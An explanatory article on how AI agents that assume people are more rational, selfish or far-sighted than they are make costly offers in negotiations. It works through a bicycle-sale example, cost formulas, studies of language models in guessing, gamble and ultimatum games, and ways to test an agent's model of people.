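# Costs to humans when AI agents overestimate human rationality in negotiation and coordination

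## What it means to overestimate human rationality

An AI agent is a program that pursues a goal over many steps with little supervision. Some agents haggle with people over prices, divide up shared work or run auctions. Their success depends on what people do, so they act on a human model, a stated or implicit expectation of how people will behave. An agent overestimates human rationality when it expects people to be more self-interested than they are, to reason further ahead or to make fewer mistakes. *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2025) found a bias of this kind in 2024 language models when they predicted people's choices between gambles. In a negotiation or a joint project, an agent with the same bias can make offers that people refuse and plans that they do not carry out.

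The terms for describing this error come from game theory, the mathematical study of situations where each party's best choice depends on what the others choose.

### Best response and equilibrium

Suppose an agent is selling a used bicycle for its owner, who is the agent's principal. The owner would rather keep the bicycle than take less than $100. The buyer, the agent's counterpart, values it at $200, so a sale creates a surplus of $100 for the two sides to split. The agent may ask $120, $150 or $190. It can make only one offer, which the buyer accepts or rejects, because the owner leaves town that night.

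A best response is the action that gives a player the highest payoff, given what that player expects the others to do. If the agent expects the buyer to pay up to $150, its best response is to ask $150. In a Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. Holt and Roth (2004), in *The Nash equilibrium*, suggest testing for this by having all the players announce their plans at once and seeing whether anyone wants to change. Camerer, Ho and Chong (2004), in *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games*, split the idea into two assumptions, that players choose sensibly given their beliefs and that their beliefs about one another are correct. The second assumption is more demanding, because a sensible person can still guess wrong about a stranger.

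The bicycle sale has more than one Nash equilibrium. In one, the buyer plans to accept $120 or $150 but refuse $190, and the agent asks $150. Neither side gains by changing its plan alone. But the buyer would give up a $10 gain by carrying out the threat to refuse $190. A subgame-perfect equilibrium rules out such threats. We find one by working out what the player with the last move would do, then reasoning backwards. A buyer who cares only about money accepts any of the three prices, so the agent asks $190 and keeps $90 of the surplus. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* adds that this forecast comes true only if the players foresee that all of them will reason this way.

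People who design mechanisms use the same concepts. A mechanism is a set of rules, such as an auction, that turns people's bids or reports into an outcome. It is strategy-proof if nobody can gain by misreporting what they want. In the American clearinghouse that matches medical graduates to hospitals, which Holt and Roth describe, applicants do best by listing their true preferences.

### What people want, how far they look ahead, how often they slip

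In the subgame-perfect forecast, the buyer pays $190. Many real buyers would not, because they also care about how the two sides split the surplus. Modelers usually represent this by adding a fairness term to the money payoff, as Teo (2026) describes for a similar bargaining game in *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines*. Suppose the buyer considers half the surplus, $50, a fair share and counts each dollar below it as a 50-cent loss. At $190 the buyer gains $10 but falls $40 short, for a payoff of 10 − 0.5 × 40 = −10. Refusing gives a payoff of zero, so this buyer would carry out the threat that seemed empty under backward reasoning.

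Strictly speaking, that refusal is not irrational. A player's payoffs may reflect anything the player cares about, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, and game theory does not assume that players are selfish. The agent's mistake is to treat the player's payoffs as money alone. This still counts as overestimating rationality in the sense used for AI agents, because the agent expects people to be more self-interested than they are.

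An agent can also overestimate people's foresight even when it is right about what they want. Suppose the owner stays in town one more day. A buyer who refuses tonight can come back tomorrow and name a price, and the agent will take anything over $100. Waiting costs the buyer $30 in bus fares. A buyer who thinks ahead to tomorrow expects to gain nearly $70 by waiting, and so turns down $150 tonight (a gain of $50) but accepts $120 (a gain of $80). An agent that expects this much foresight asks $120, when many buyers who think only about tonight would have paid $150.

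Level-k models classify people by how many steps of strategic reasoning they take. A level-0 player guesses naively, a level-1 player best-responds to level 0, a level-2 player best-responds to level 1, and so on. The standard illustration is the beauty contest game, in which everyone picks a number from 0 to 100 and the pick closest to two-thirds of the average wins. Naive guesses average 50, so level 1 picks 33 and level 2 picks 22. In the only equilibrium, everyone picks zero. Camerer and colleagues report that group averages typically land between 20 and 35. In their variant of the model, each player expects the others to be a mixture of all the lower levels, and they find that an average of about 1.5 steps of thinking fits many games.

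That figure is in dispute. Wright and Leyton-Brown (2013), in *Predicting Human Behavior in Unrepeated, Simultaneous-Move Games*, fitted the same model to ten sets of experimental data and put the average between 0.51 and 0.59 steps. By either estimate, an agent that assumes people take unlimited steps of reasoning greatly overestimates how far they reason.

In one game that Camerer and colleagues discuss, people were better at spotting their own best option than at using the fact that someone else would spot theirs. The first player had an option that paid the most whatever the second player did, and 92% took it. The second player only had to predict this choice and respond to it, but 36% failed to. People don't make this error in every game, though. When players simultaneously decide whether to enter a market with room for only some of them, the number who enter is close to equilibrium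 even on the first try.

People also slip, and they slip more often when a slip is cheap. Quantal response captures this. In its usual form, the logit, the probability that a person chooses action *a* is

P(*a*) = exp(λ · u(*a*)) / Σ exp(λ · u(*a*′)),

where u(*a*) is the payoff that the person expects from *a* and the sum runs over all the available actions. The precision λ sets how sharply people respond to differences in payoff. At λ = 0 they choose at random, and as λ grows they approach a perfect best response. Take a buyer who cares only about money and faces the $190 price, a gain of $10. With λ at zero the buyer accepts half the time, with λ at 0.05 per dollar 62% of the time, and with λ at 0.5 more than 99% of the time. However low λ falls, acceptance of a profitable offer never drops below half. If most people refuse such an offer, slips alone cannot be the reason.

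λ is a poor score for how rational somebody is, because its value depends on the unit of payoff and on the game. Counting payoffs in cents instead of dollars divides λ by a hundred. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) explains this property while fitting the formula to language models, but it does not compare its estimates with human values of λ. Estimates for people can differ tenfold from one game to another, according to *The Focal Quantal Response Equilibrium* (2023). An agent that learned λ from one kind of bargaining therefore has little justification for using it in another.

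An agent also can't reliably predict human play by adding random error to the equilibrium forecast, because errors can compound when players respond to each other's mistakes. Holt and Roth point to experiments in which play ended up at the opposite end of the range from the only equilibrium.

Limited foresight and slips do seem to be separate. In Wright and Leyton-Brown's comparison, the model that combined them predicted new data better than the established models that had only one of them, and the behavioural models as a group beat a forecast based on Nash equilibrium. It is harder to infer the cause from behaviour alone. In a prisoner's dilemma, each of two players earns more by defecting whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. Self-interested players who reason back from a known last round defect throughout. *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (Zheng,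 Zhou and Wang, 2025) compares language models' play with human data in which people cooperated 10% of the time in one-round games and 21% of the time in four-round games. An agent that knows only these two percentages cannot tell whether the extra cooperation came from people who like to return a favour or from people who never reason back from the end.

### What the error costs

Write *q* for how people really act, as a probability for each thing they might do, and *q*′ for what the agent expects. An agent is calibrated when the two match. Let *b*(*q*′) be the agent's best response to its expectation. People go on acting according to *q* whatever the agent believes, so

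agent's loss = U_A(*b*(*q*), *q*) − U_A(*b*(*q*′), *q*)

person's cost = U_P(*b*(*q*), *q*) − U_P(*b*(*q*′), *q*)

where U_A and U_P are the average payoffs of the agent and the person. The agent's loss is never negative, because *b*(*q*) is by definition the action that pays the agent most when people act according to *q*. No such guarantee covers the person. The agent was not choosing with the person's payoff in view, so its mistake can land on either side of zero.

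In the bicycle example, suppose real buyers mind unfairness as described above, think only about tonight, and choose with λ = 0.05. We can then use the logit formula to calculate their acceptance curve, which is the share who accept at each price, and the average gains in money.

| Price asked | Buyers who accept | Agent's average gain | Buyer's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| $120 | 98.2% | $19.60 | $78.60 |
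| $150 | 92.4% | $46.20 | $46.20 |
| $190 | 37.8% | $34.00 | $3.80 |

A calibrated agent asks $150. An agent that thinks buyers care only about money asks $190, which loses it $12.20 a sale and costs the buyer $42.40, more than three times as much. An agent that expects buyers to see the advantage of coming back tomorrow asks $120. It loses $26.60, while the buyer gains $32.40 that they would not have gained from a calibrated agent.

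A wrong forecast can also cost nothing. For example, an agent that accounts for fairness but assumes buyers never make mistakes expects nobody to accept $190 and everybody to accept $150. Both predictions are wrong, but the agent still asks $150, as it would with an accurate forecast. A forecast's accuracy and usefulness therefore need separate measures. *Neural Networks for Predicting Human Interactions in Repeated Games* (2019) scores its models of human play on both, using "economic value" to mean what a player would earn by best-responding to a model's predictions.

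The same belief costs both sides money once the agent may ask any whole-dollar price. The agent now asks $183, the most that a buyer who never makes mistakes would pay. Real buyers are almost indifferent at that price, and only about half accept. Asking $165 would have earned the agent about $10 more on average and the buyer about $19 more. Overestimating people's reliability does harm in cases like this, where the agent leaves the other side barely enough reason to accept.

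Camerer and colleagues used five sets of experiments to compute what a player would have earned by best-responding to people's actual choices, and what the same player would have earned by best-responding to a Nash forecast. The difference, which is the agent's loss as defined above, ranged from 7% of the attainable payoff to 56%. The largest loss was in a group of games whose equilibrium requires players to randomise. In those games, a player who trusted the Nash forecast would have earned slightly less than the average participant did without one. The calculation does not include gains or losses for the people on the other side.

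Both formulas take *q* as given, and *q* has to describe how people treat the agent in particular. In an experiment by Barak and Costa-Gomes, described in Teo's literature review, participants in a beauty contest picked significantly lower numbers, closer to equilibrium, against language models than against people. Data on how humans bargain with each other may therefore give the wrong *q* for an agent.

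### Compared with what?

The person's cost, as defined, compares the mistaken agent with a calibrated one. Other comparisons give different answers. *Counterfactual harm* (2022) argues more generally that a measure of harm needs a stated default action, which can be something other than doing nothing.

The buyer's cost from facing the agent that asks $190 depends on the comparison. The agent leaves the buyer with $3.80 on average, which is $42.40 less than a calibrated agent would. Liu and colleagues note that people also overestimate each other's rationality, so suppose a human seller would ask $190 half the time and $150 the other half. That seller would leave the buyer with $25 on average, so the cost of facing the agent instead is $21.20. Compared with no deal at all, the cost is −$3.80, because the buyer gains a little from the chance to buy.

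The right baseline depends on the question. Comparison with the calibrated agent isolates the effect of the wrong human model, and "cost" without further qualification means the cost against that baseline. A firm deciding whether to replace its sales staff with an agent needs the comparison with the human seller, while a buyer deciding whether to answer the advertisement at all needs the comparison with no deal.

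Under the definition in *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022), whether someone is harmed depends on the choice of utility function as well as on the default. The $3.80 average payoff counts only money. If the buyer's dislike of an unfair split counts as a real loss, a purchase at $190 is worth −$10 to the buyer, and the 37.8% who accept at that price do so by mistake. The average payoff is then −$3.80, so the buyer would have been better off never meeting the agent.

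## How to test whether an agent overestimates people

The harm from an agent's wrong model of people depends on the gap between *q*, how people really act, and *q*′, how the agent expects them to act. Testers can measure *q* by watching people. To find *q*′, they can ask the agent for a forecast or infer it from the agent's own moves. Both methods have produced evidence that language models overestimate people, but the results are easy to misread, and one of the best known looks different after a simple calculation.

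### Forecasts of human choices

The most direct test is to have the agent predict choices that researchers have already recorded people making. Liu and colleagues used a public dataset of choices between gambles, such as $5 for certain against a 50% chance of $10. They took 9,831 problems, each answered by at least 15 people, and asked five models from 2024 to predict what a participant would choose. They then compared the predictions with people's real choices and with the simple rule of taking the gamble with the higher expected value (the payoffs weighted by their probabilities). Each model except Claude 3 Opus made its predictions in two ways, by answering immediately and by reasoning step by step first.

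| | With expected value, answering at once | With expected value, step by step | With real choices, answering at once | With real choices, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.28 | 0.94 | 0.48 | 0.61 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 0.41 | 0.93 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| Claude 3 Opus | – | 0.76 | – | 0.58 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.34 | 0.80 | 0.53 | 0.62 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.18 | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.46 |

People's choices have a correlation of 0.48 with expected value, where 1 means perfect agreement. All five models, when reasoning step by step, predicted that people would follow expected value more closely than they do, and the stronger models overestimated this the most.

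Without that reasoning, every model fell below the human figure. The quick answers also matched real choices less well, so they did not give a more realistic picture of people. Liu and colleagues fitted 18 models of decision-making to GPT-4-Turbo's quick answers, and the best fit suggested that it sometimes weighed the probabilities properly and sometimes ignored them. A model can therefore have a low correlation with the rational rule because it handles the problem badly.

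Scoring predictions of single choices in this way can make a forecaster seem to overestimate people's rationality without having misjudged anyone. If 60% of people take the gamble with the higher expected value, a forecaster who has to name one option should name that gamble every time. A tester can avoid this problem by asking for the percentage of people who choose each option. Liu and colleagues did that too, and found the same pattern with slightly lower correlations. An agent also needs these percentages to work out an acceptance curve.

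When the researchers also asked GPT-4o to make the same predictions for monkeys, those forecasts were closer to humans' actual choices than its forecasts for humans were. The model could evidently produce a less rational pattern of choices but did not apply it to people.

Expected value is a narrow standard of rationality. Someone who takes a certain $5 over a 50% chance of $11 gives up 50 cents on average, but may simply dislike risk. A gamble also involves no other player. The results show that these models misjudged how people handle risk, but they are weak evidence of whether the models would expect too much self-interest or foresight from someone in a negotiation.

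In a second task, Liu and colleagues had the models reason in the other direction, from choices to preferences. They borrowed an experiment in which people ranked 47 choices between sets of candies by how strongly each suggested that the chooser liked a particular candy. For example, someone who takes that candy over two others probably likes it more than someone who takes it over just one. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its ranking had a correlation of 0.97 with the human ranking. The correlation was 0.87 when electric shocks replaced the candies.

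That result is not clearly a success for the model, because people in this task assume that the chooser is rational. Their candy rankings correlated at 0.98 with a formula built on that assumption. GPT-4o had learned the same assumption, which the gambling data contradict. Human judges are therefore poor at spotting this kind of error. They may find an agent's account of how people behave convincing because they share its mistake, so testers should score the agent's forecasts against recorded behaviour.

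### The guessing game

The beauty contest, or guessing game, adds other players, and a tester can infer what a player expects of them from the number that player picks. When the target is two-thirds of the average, a player who picks 22 acts as though the others will average about 33, and a player who picks zero acts as though everyone else will pick zero.

Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues (2025), in *Strategizing with AI*, gave this game to GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick. They recreated 16 versions from five earlier studies of people, told the models who the opponents were, and collected 50 answers per model for each version. In one version, with undergraduate opponents and a target of two-thirds of the average, the models' averages ranged from 2.8 to 22.2, while people in the original study had averaged 36.7. The researchers conclude that models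 tend to see their competitors as more sophisticated than human players do. *AI Overestimates How Smart People Are, According to HSE Economists*, HSE University's news item about the study, adds that the models often play "too smart" and lose.

A guess below the human average is not yet an error, though, because the winning number is itself below the average. Suppose there are *n* players, the target is a fraction *p* of the average, and the agent's opponents average *m*. The agent's own guess *x* counts towards the average, so a guess that lands exactly on the target satisfies

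*x* = *p* · ((*n* − 1)*m* + *x*) / *n*, which gives *x* = *p*(*n* − 1)*m* / (*n* − *p*).

In one of the human studies, first-year economics students played in groups of 18, with a target of two-thirds of the average guess, and guessed 29.3 on average. Against 17 such students, the best guess is (2/3 × 17 × 29.3) / (18 − 2/3), or about 19. Guesses of 20 and zero are both below the human average, but an agent that guesses 20 is nearly right, while one that guesses zero is far too low.

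We can make the same calculation for each of the four 18-player versions for which Alekseenko and colleagues give a human average.

| Opponents and target | Human average | Best guess | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undergraduates, one-half | 27.1 | 13.1 | 12.7 | 20.4 | 19.6 | 9.2 | 2.0 |
| Undergraduates, two-thirds | 36.7 | 24.0 | 16.2 | 22.0 | 22.2 | 14.9 | 2.8 |
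| First-year economics students, two-thirds | 29.3 | 19.2 | 20.6 | 26.1 | 23.7 | 23.3 | 15.9 |
| Game theory conference audience, two-thirds | 19.0 | 12.4 | 15.3 | 20.5 | 21.6 | 7.4 | 0.7 |

Of the 20 model averages, 18 are below the human average but only 11 are below the best guess. Llama 4 Maverick overestimated its opponents in all four versions, and Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in three. Both GPT models guessed too high in three versions, which means they expected less sophistication than people showed. Claude Sonnet 4 came within two points of the best guess twice. The claim that models play too smart and lose fits Llama well, but GPT-4o mostly erred in the opposite direction.

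The formula can also be used to estimate what average an agent expected, given its guess. GPT-4o guessed 26.1 against the first-year students, which would be the best guess if it expected them to average about 40. Llama guessed 2.8 against the undergraduates, which fits an expected average of about 4, but their actual average was 37.

These are approximations because whoever comes closest wins a real contest, so the spread of the other guesses matters as well as their average. A model's average can also combine two kinds of answer. Llama's guesses against the first-year students averaged 15.9 with a standard deviation of 10, so many were far from 16.

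The instructions to the models raise a bigger difficulty. They told each model that it belonged to the same group as its opponents and had the same skills, knowledge and intelligence. A model that takes this literally might try to answer as a typical student would. Its answer should then be compared with the human average, and 20 is too low. This setup suits a study of whether models can stand in for human participants, which was one of the aims of Alekseenko and colleagues. An agent that plays against people as itself should be compared with the best guess, and its instructions should not ask it to act as one of those people.

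Some versions of the game can't measure what a player expects of others. With two players and a two-thirds target, the lower number always wins, because two-thirds of the midpoint is always nearer to the lower guess. Zero is then a safe choice whatever the other player does. *Approximating Human Strategic Reasoning with LLM-Enhanced Recursive Reasoners Leveraging Multi-agent Hypergames* (2025) used this version to study how deeply language models reason. It can test whether a model notices that zero is safe, but a model may pick zero whatever it thinks of its opponent. People often don't notice that zero is safe. In a study that Alekseenko and colleagues cite, only 10% of undergraduates and 37% of a professional audience chose it. None of the 500 two-player answers that Alekseenko and colleagues collected from models explained why zero is safe. Three-player contests have a milder form of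 the same problem, since one low guess lowers the average.

In *LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans*, Kim (2025) had 28 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google play the "guess two-thirds of the average" game. Each model played 50 times against each of three types of opponent, described as "humans", "other AI models" and "AI models like you". 21 of the 28 models guessed clearly lower against AIs than against humans. Among those 21, the median guess was 20 against humans and zero against either kind of AI.

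The gap between 20 and zero partly reflects selection, because Kim calculated it only for models that had already shown a gap. Among the other seven models, GPT-3.5 Turbo always guessed 50 and GPT-4.1 nano always guessed zero, whoever the opponent was.

Kim collected no human data and did not tell the models how many people they faced or what kind of people they were, so nobody can calculate an exact best guess. But human groups typically average between 20 and 35, which puts the best guess in a large group at roughly 13 to 23. A guess of 20 falls inside that range, so the typical model in Kim's selection had a reasonable picture of people. Only a model like GPT-4.1 nano clearly overestimated them. Kim's title is about how models rank humans against machines, and a model can rank humans lower while being right about how humans play.

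People can also overestimate machines. *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (Barak and Costa-Gomes, 2025) reports that participants guessed lower against language models than against people. It also reports that both models, GPT-3.5 and Claude 2, guessed 50, as a naive level-0 player might.

### Stated beliefs and actions

Inferring an agent's expectations from its move assumes that it acts on them, and sometimes it doesn't. In the bicycle sale, a tester could ask the agent what share of buyers would accept each price and then, separately, let it choose a price. Suppose its forecasts match the real acceptance curve, under which $150 earns it the most, but it asks for $190. The error is then in how the agent chooses a price from its forecasts, so more data about buyers would not help. Someone who saw only the price would wrongly conclude that the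 agent thinks buyers care only about money.

Alekseenko and colleagues reprint an answer from GPT-4o mini that has a fault of this kind. The reasoning in the answer is that students might start from 50, which would make 33 a natural guess, and that some would go lower. The model estimates that the others will average 22, and then picks 22. But it had only one opponent, so the lower number was certain to win. If that opponent picked 22, a guess of 22 would only tie, while any lower guess would win.

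Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, measured the gap more systematically in three open-weight models, whose internals can be inspected. The models played repeated two-action games against a program that chose its actions with fixed probabilities. The researchers trained probes, which are simple statistical readouts, to recover information about the opponent from a model's internal activity as it chose its action. They also asked the models directly about the opponent. The probes were generally more accurate than the models' own statements.

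They then calculated what each model would have earned by best-responding to the beliefs that the probes recovered. In about 95% of games, this would have earned more than the model's actual play. For Llama 3.1 70B, it would have achieved 96% of the possible improvement. Best-responding to the models' stated beliefs, which were less accurate, would also have beaten their actual play. The models played worse than their beliefs allowed partly because they tended to favour one action's letter over the other's.

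The opponents in these games were programs, so the experiment does not show what the models expect of people. The prompt also discouraged written reasoning by asking for only a single letter. Still, the result makes one bad move weaker evidence that an agent has a bad model of people. Putting the recovered beliefs into the prompt changed the models' actions a great deal but did not reliably raise their payoffs. Writing down a forecast may change an agent's next move in the same way, so it is safer to ask for forecasts and actions in separate conversations.

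Beliefs and actions can also diverge over time. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, Teo (2026) tested six sizes of Qwen 2.5, a model family from 2024, in a public goods game. Each of four players receives 20 tokens a round and can put any number of them into a shared pot. Every token in the pot returns 0.4 tokens to each player, so a player who cares only about money contributes nothing. In one part of the study, Teo told the models what the others would contribute on average and recorded how much the models contributed. For each one-token increase in that average, the largest model contributed between 0.47 and 0.70 tokens more, depending on the settings. This is close to the usual 0.5 to 0.7 among people who cooperate when others do.

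Over ten rounds, however, human contributions fell by 0.91 tokens a round, while the average contribution at every model size rose slightly. Teo attributes this to a model picking a level of reasoning to suit the type of game and then keeping it, without revising its beliefs during the game. A test that covered only the first round would miss this difference. In the beauty contest, guesses from each model size also clustered on one or two numbers, while human guesses spread over several levels of reasoning. Running many copies of one model is therefore a poor way to find out how much people vary.

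Newer models seem able to learn about an opponent as they play. *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs* (Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-5.1, two Gemini 2.5 models and an open model from OpenAI with 411 people at rock-paper-scissors. Each game lasted 300 rounds against one of 15 bots with patterns that an attentive player could exploit. A player who assumed a perfectly rational opponent would choose at random and win a third of the time. The leading models won more often than people did, and the programs that best described their play included a more elaborate model of the opponent than those that best described people's play. So these models don't keep assuming perfect rationality when they have hundreds of rounds of evidence against it, but an agent that makes one offer to a stranger has no such evidence.

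### Wording, opponents and reasoning effort

The same model can pass or fail depending on how the tester presents the question. Alekseenko and colleagues repeated their experiment with synonyms replacing the original wording, and again with the game disguised as a television show in which contestants put stones into a pot. Against undergraduates with a two-thirds target, where the best guess is 24, GPT-4o mini's average rose from 22 in the original wording to 34 with synonyms and 29 in the television version. Claude Sonnet 4's average hardly changed, at 16, 17 and 17. Against first-year economics students, Llama 4 Maverick's average dropped from 16 to 4 in the television version. The ranking of the models stayed roughly the same throughout, but a ranking isn't enough to determine whether a given model overestimates people.

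Framing matters in other games too. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* describes a bluffing game in which new wording raised GPT-4o mini's bluffing rate from 8% to about 65%, while Claude Haiku's stayed near 59%. A tester can't assume that one model is insensitive to wording because another was.

How the prompt describes the opponents often has a larger effect. One of the human studies sorted players by their scores on the cognitive reflection test, a short set of puzzles with tempting wrong answers, and found that high scorers picked lower numbers. All five models correctly guessed lower against high scorers. With a two-thirds target, GPT-4o guessed 30 against low scorers and 9 against high scorers, while Gemini 2.5 Flash went from 25 to 0.4. Gemini's adjustment is probably far too large. Even an audience at a game theory conference averaged 19, which makes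 the best guess about 12, and people who do well on a few puzzles probably don't reason much more deeply than that audience.

In a contest against first-year economics students, Gemini guessed 23. Against people described in the prompt only as feeling neither anger nor sadness, it guessed almost exactly zero, though that contest had three players and a slightly different target. An agent may therefore make sensible assumptions about novices and still treat an unspecified adult as a perfect reasoner. A firm that plans to use an agent with customers should test it with the same description of them that it will be given once deployed.

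Reasoning effort had the largest effect in the gambling study, raising GPT-4o's correlation with expected value from 0.28 to 0.94. Greater model size can have a similar effect. Alekseenko and colleagues also tested older Llama models of different sizes against the undergraduates. The smallest model's guesses averaged 53, far above the best guess, while the largest model's averaged 18, some way below it. According to Teo's literature review, a 2024 study of a bargaining game found that models with higher reasoning ability came closer to the theoretical solution than to human results.

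More reasoning does not always have this effect. Kim ran the reasoning models at their highest settings, and most of them still guessed around 20 against humans while guessing zero, the equilibrium, against AIs. However, Kim did not vary reasoning effort within a model, so these results cannot show what the extra reasoning changed. The gambling study has a cleaner design because it ran the same model on the same problems with and without step-by-step reasoning.

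Some apparent differences between models come from faults in the test. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* corrects its authors' own earlier results. They had limited the length of answers, and when some models ran out of room before giving a move, the software silently filled in a fixed one. This invalidated the whole profile of one model. Teo found that a small Qwen model guessed about 1 in the beauty contest when its parameters were stored at four-bit precision and about 45 at eight-bit. A tester who had only the four-bit version might have mistaken it for a sophisticated player.

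Most of these results come from models released in 2024 and 2025. The results vary so much between models of the same year, and between two wordings of the same question, that they are a weak guide to any later model, so an agent built on a newer model needs its own test.

### Overestimated rationality or overestimated cooperativeness

An agent can also expect too much kindness from people. That error needs the opposite correction from overestimating their rationality, and measuring only the size of an agent's errors doesn't show which of the two it is making.

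Much of the published evidence concerns how models play, so it does not show whether they overestimate people. Teo's review covers fifteen studies from 2022 to 2026 that compare models with people in strategic games. It finds that models tend to be fairer than people, more cooperative or closer to equilibrium, depending on the game. In a one-round prisoner's dilemma, GPT-3.5 cooperated 65% of the time and people 37%. Models also made more equal offers in bargaining games. The review is limited because Teo worked largely from abstracts and could seldom extract effect sizes. Two of the studies had no human participants, and many others took their human figures from separate experiments under different conditions.

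Even with better data, a model's cooperation would reveal little about how it predicts people will behave. In a one-round prisoner's dilemma, a player who cares only about their own payoff defects whatever they believe the other player will do. A model that cooperates may predict that people will cooperate, or it may have learned to be agreeable in training. Teo's experiment gives some support to the second explanation, since instruction-tuned versions of Qwen made higher opening contributions than versions without that training.

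Forecasts are more informative if the tester records the direction of each error. If 37% of people cooperate, an agent that predicts 10% expects too much self-interest, and one that predicts 65% expects too much cooperation, though each is off by about 27 points. An agent might make the first mistake when it haggles and the second when it plans shared work, and an average over both tasks would hide the difference.

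Different games test different parts of an agent's model of people. In a dictator game, one person divides a sum of money and the other has no say. The divider doesn't have to predict anyone else's behaviour, so an agent that forecasts stingier splits than people make has probably misjudged what people want. In a guessing game with many players and a single prize, players have little room for kindness, so forecasting guesses that are too low suggests that the agent has misjudged how deeply people reason. To check whether an agent overestimates people's reliability, a tester can use choices in which one option is better by any standard, such as $10 rather than $5, and see whether the agent allows for the few people who will choose the worse one.

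Repeated games can separate an agent's assumptions about people's motives from its assumptions about their foresight if the tester asks for a forecast for each round. In a public goods game that players know will last ten rounds, an agent that expects self-interested people who reason back from the end will predict contributions of zero from the first round. An agent that expects too much cooperation will predict high contributions through the tenth. Real players start by contributing around half of their tokens and gradually give less. An agent that predicts the right start but a drop to zero in the second round has judged people's initial goodwill correctly but overestimated how quickly they abandon it.

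A test that assumes a game of known length must tell the players when the game ends. The first version of *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* compared models' cooperation in a repeated prisoner's dilemma with the equilibrium for a game of known length, which is constant defection, but its prompts never told the models how many rounds there would be. When the end is unknown, cooperating for as long as the other side does can also be an equilibrium, so the models' cooperation rates of around 90% did not show that they had failed to reason strategically.

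*The Internal Anatomy of Strategic Choice in Large Language Models* (2026) provides a broader set of human data for such tests. It compares models with people across all 144 types of game in which two players have two options each and rank the four possible outcomes. It orders games by how much reasoning the equilibrium requires and separates coordination games in which both players prefer the same outcome from those in which their interests conflict. The paper examines the models' own choices, but a tester could ask an agent to predict the human choices. Errors that grew with the amount of reasoning required would suggest that the agent had overestimated people's foresight. Errors concentrated in the games with conflicting interests would suggest that it had misjudged their motives.

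## What a refused offer costs each side

The bicycle sale, in which the agent can name only one price, is a version of the ultimatum game. One player, the proposer, offers to split a sum of money with another, the responder. If the responder accepts, each takes the proposed share, and if the responder refuses, both get nothing. Asking $190 for the bicycle amounts to offering the buyer $10 of a $100 surplus.

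In a subgame-perfect equilibrium, a responder who cares only about money accepts any positive offer, so the proposer offers next to nothing. *On the Stochasticity of Ultimatum Games* (Qi, Xu and colleagues, 2022) gives the exact amounts. If the players can divide the money as finely as they like, the proposer offers zero and the responder accepts. If they have to use whole dollars, there may be a second equilibrium, in which the proposer offers $1 because the responder would refuse zero.

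### Offers and refusals in experiments

Güth, Schmittberger and Schwarze ran the first ultimatum experiment in 1982, with sums of 4 to 10 German marks. Proposers offered 36.7% on average, and one responder turned down 1.20 marks out of 4, according to *Cultural differences in ultimatum game experiments* (Oosterbeek, Sloof and van de Kuilen, 2003). That meta-analysis combines 75 results from 37 papers, in which proposers offered 40% of the money on average and responders refused 16% of offers.

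The 16% refusal rate is a poor guide to the risk of a low offer, because most of the offers were not low. An agent that knew only that people accept 84% of offers might conclude that a 10% offer was safe. It needs to know how the acceptance rate changes with the size of the offer. *Social versus Moral preferences in the Ultimatum Game* (Capraro, 2018) describes each responder as having a minimum acceptable offer, so the acceptance rate rises as the offer passes more people's minimums. *Social preferences across different populations* reports that most responders refuse offers of 20% or less.

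The curve varies across experiments. In the studies that Oosterbeek and colleagues cite, average offers range from 26% of the sum in a Peruvian experiment with $160 at stake to 51% in a Japanese one with $50. Across their whole sample, people refused less often when the sum was larger. People were also less willing to accept when they had to state their minimum before seeing the offer, so an agent that learns its curve from these stated minimums may expect too many refusals.

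The largest set of standardised data comes from economics classes that used the same online software. *Evidence of General Economic Principles of Bargaining and Trade* (Lin, Brown and colleagues, 2023) reports on more than 6,500 pairs of students, who offered 37% on average and accepted only 64% of offers. Most were not playing for money. In the few classes known to have used real money, students accepted 92% of offers, but they also offered more, 47% on average. These classes provided only 108 observations, all from one kind of course, so nobody can tell how much of the difference the money caused.

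### The cost of a low offer

The cost of a mistaken offer depends on how often people accept offers of each size. CORE Econ's *Fair farmers, self-interested students?*, part of an online economics textbook, gives acceptance rates for American students and Kenyan farmers, using data that Henrich and colleagues published in 2006. Proposers could offer 0, 10, 20, 30, 40 or 50% of the money. Everyone in both groups refused an offer of zero. The table shows the average gains from each positive offer when the sum is 100.

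| Offer | Students who accept | Proposer's average gain | Student's average gain | Farmers who accept | Proposer's average gain | Farmer's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60% | 54.0 | 6.0 | 0% | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 20 | 65% | 52.0 | 13.0 | 10% | 8.0 | 2.0 |
| 30 | 85% | 59.5 | 25.5 | 52% | 36.4 | 15.6 |
| 40 | 90% | 54.0 | 36.0 | 96% | 57.6 | 38.4 |
| 50 | 100% | 50.0 | 50.0 | 100% | 50.0 | 50.0 |

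CORE Econ's text gives slightly different acceptance rates for some offers, such as 89% of farmers accepting 40, but the differences don't change which offer pays best.

A calibrated agent that maximizes its earnings offers 30 to a student and 40 to a farmer. An agent that assumes people are purely self-interested offers 10, the smallest positive amount on the list. With students, this mistake costs the agent 5.5 and the student 19.5. With farmers, who all refuse 10, it costs the agent 57.6 and the farmer 38.4.

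A firm that used such an agent with people like the farmers would soon notice the fault, because it would never close a deal. With people like the students, the firm's income would fall by only 9%, while those people would get 76% less than a calibrated agent would have left them. If the firm tracked only its own income, it would have little reason to look for the fault.

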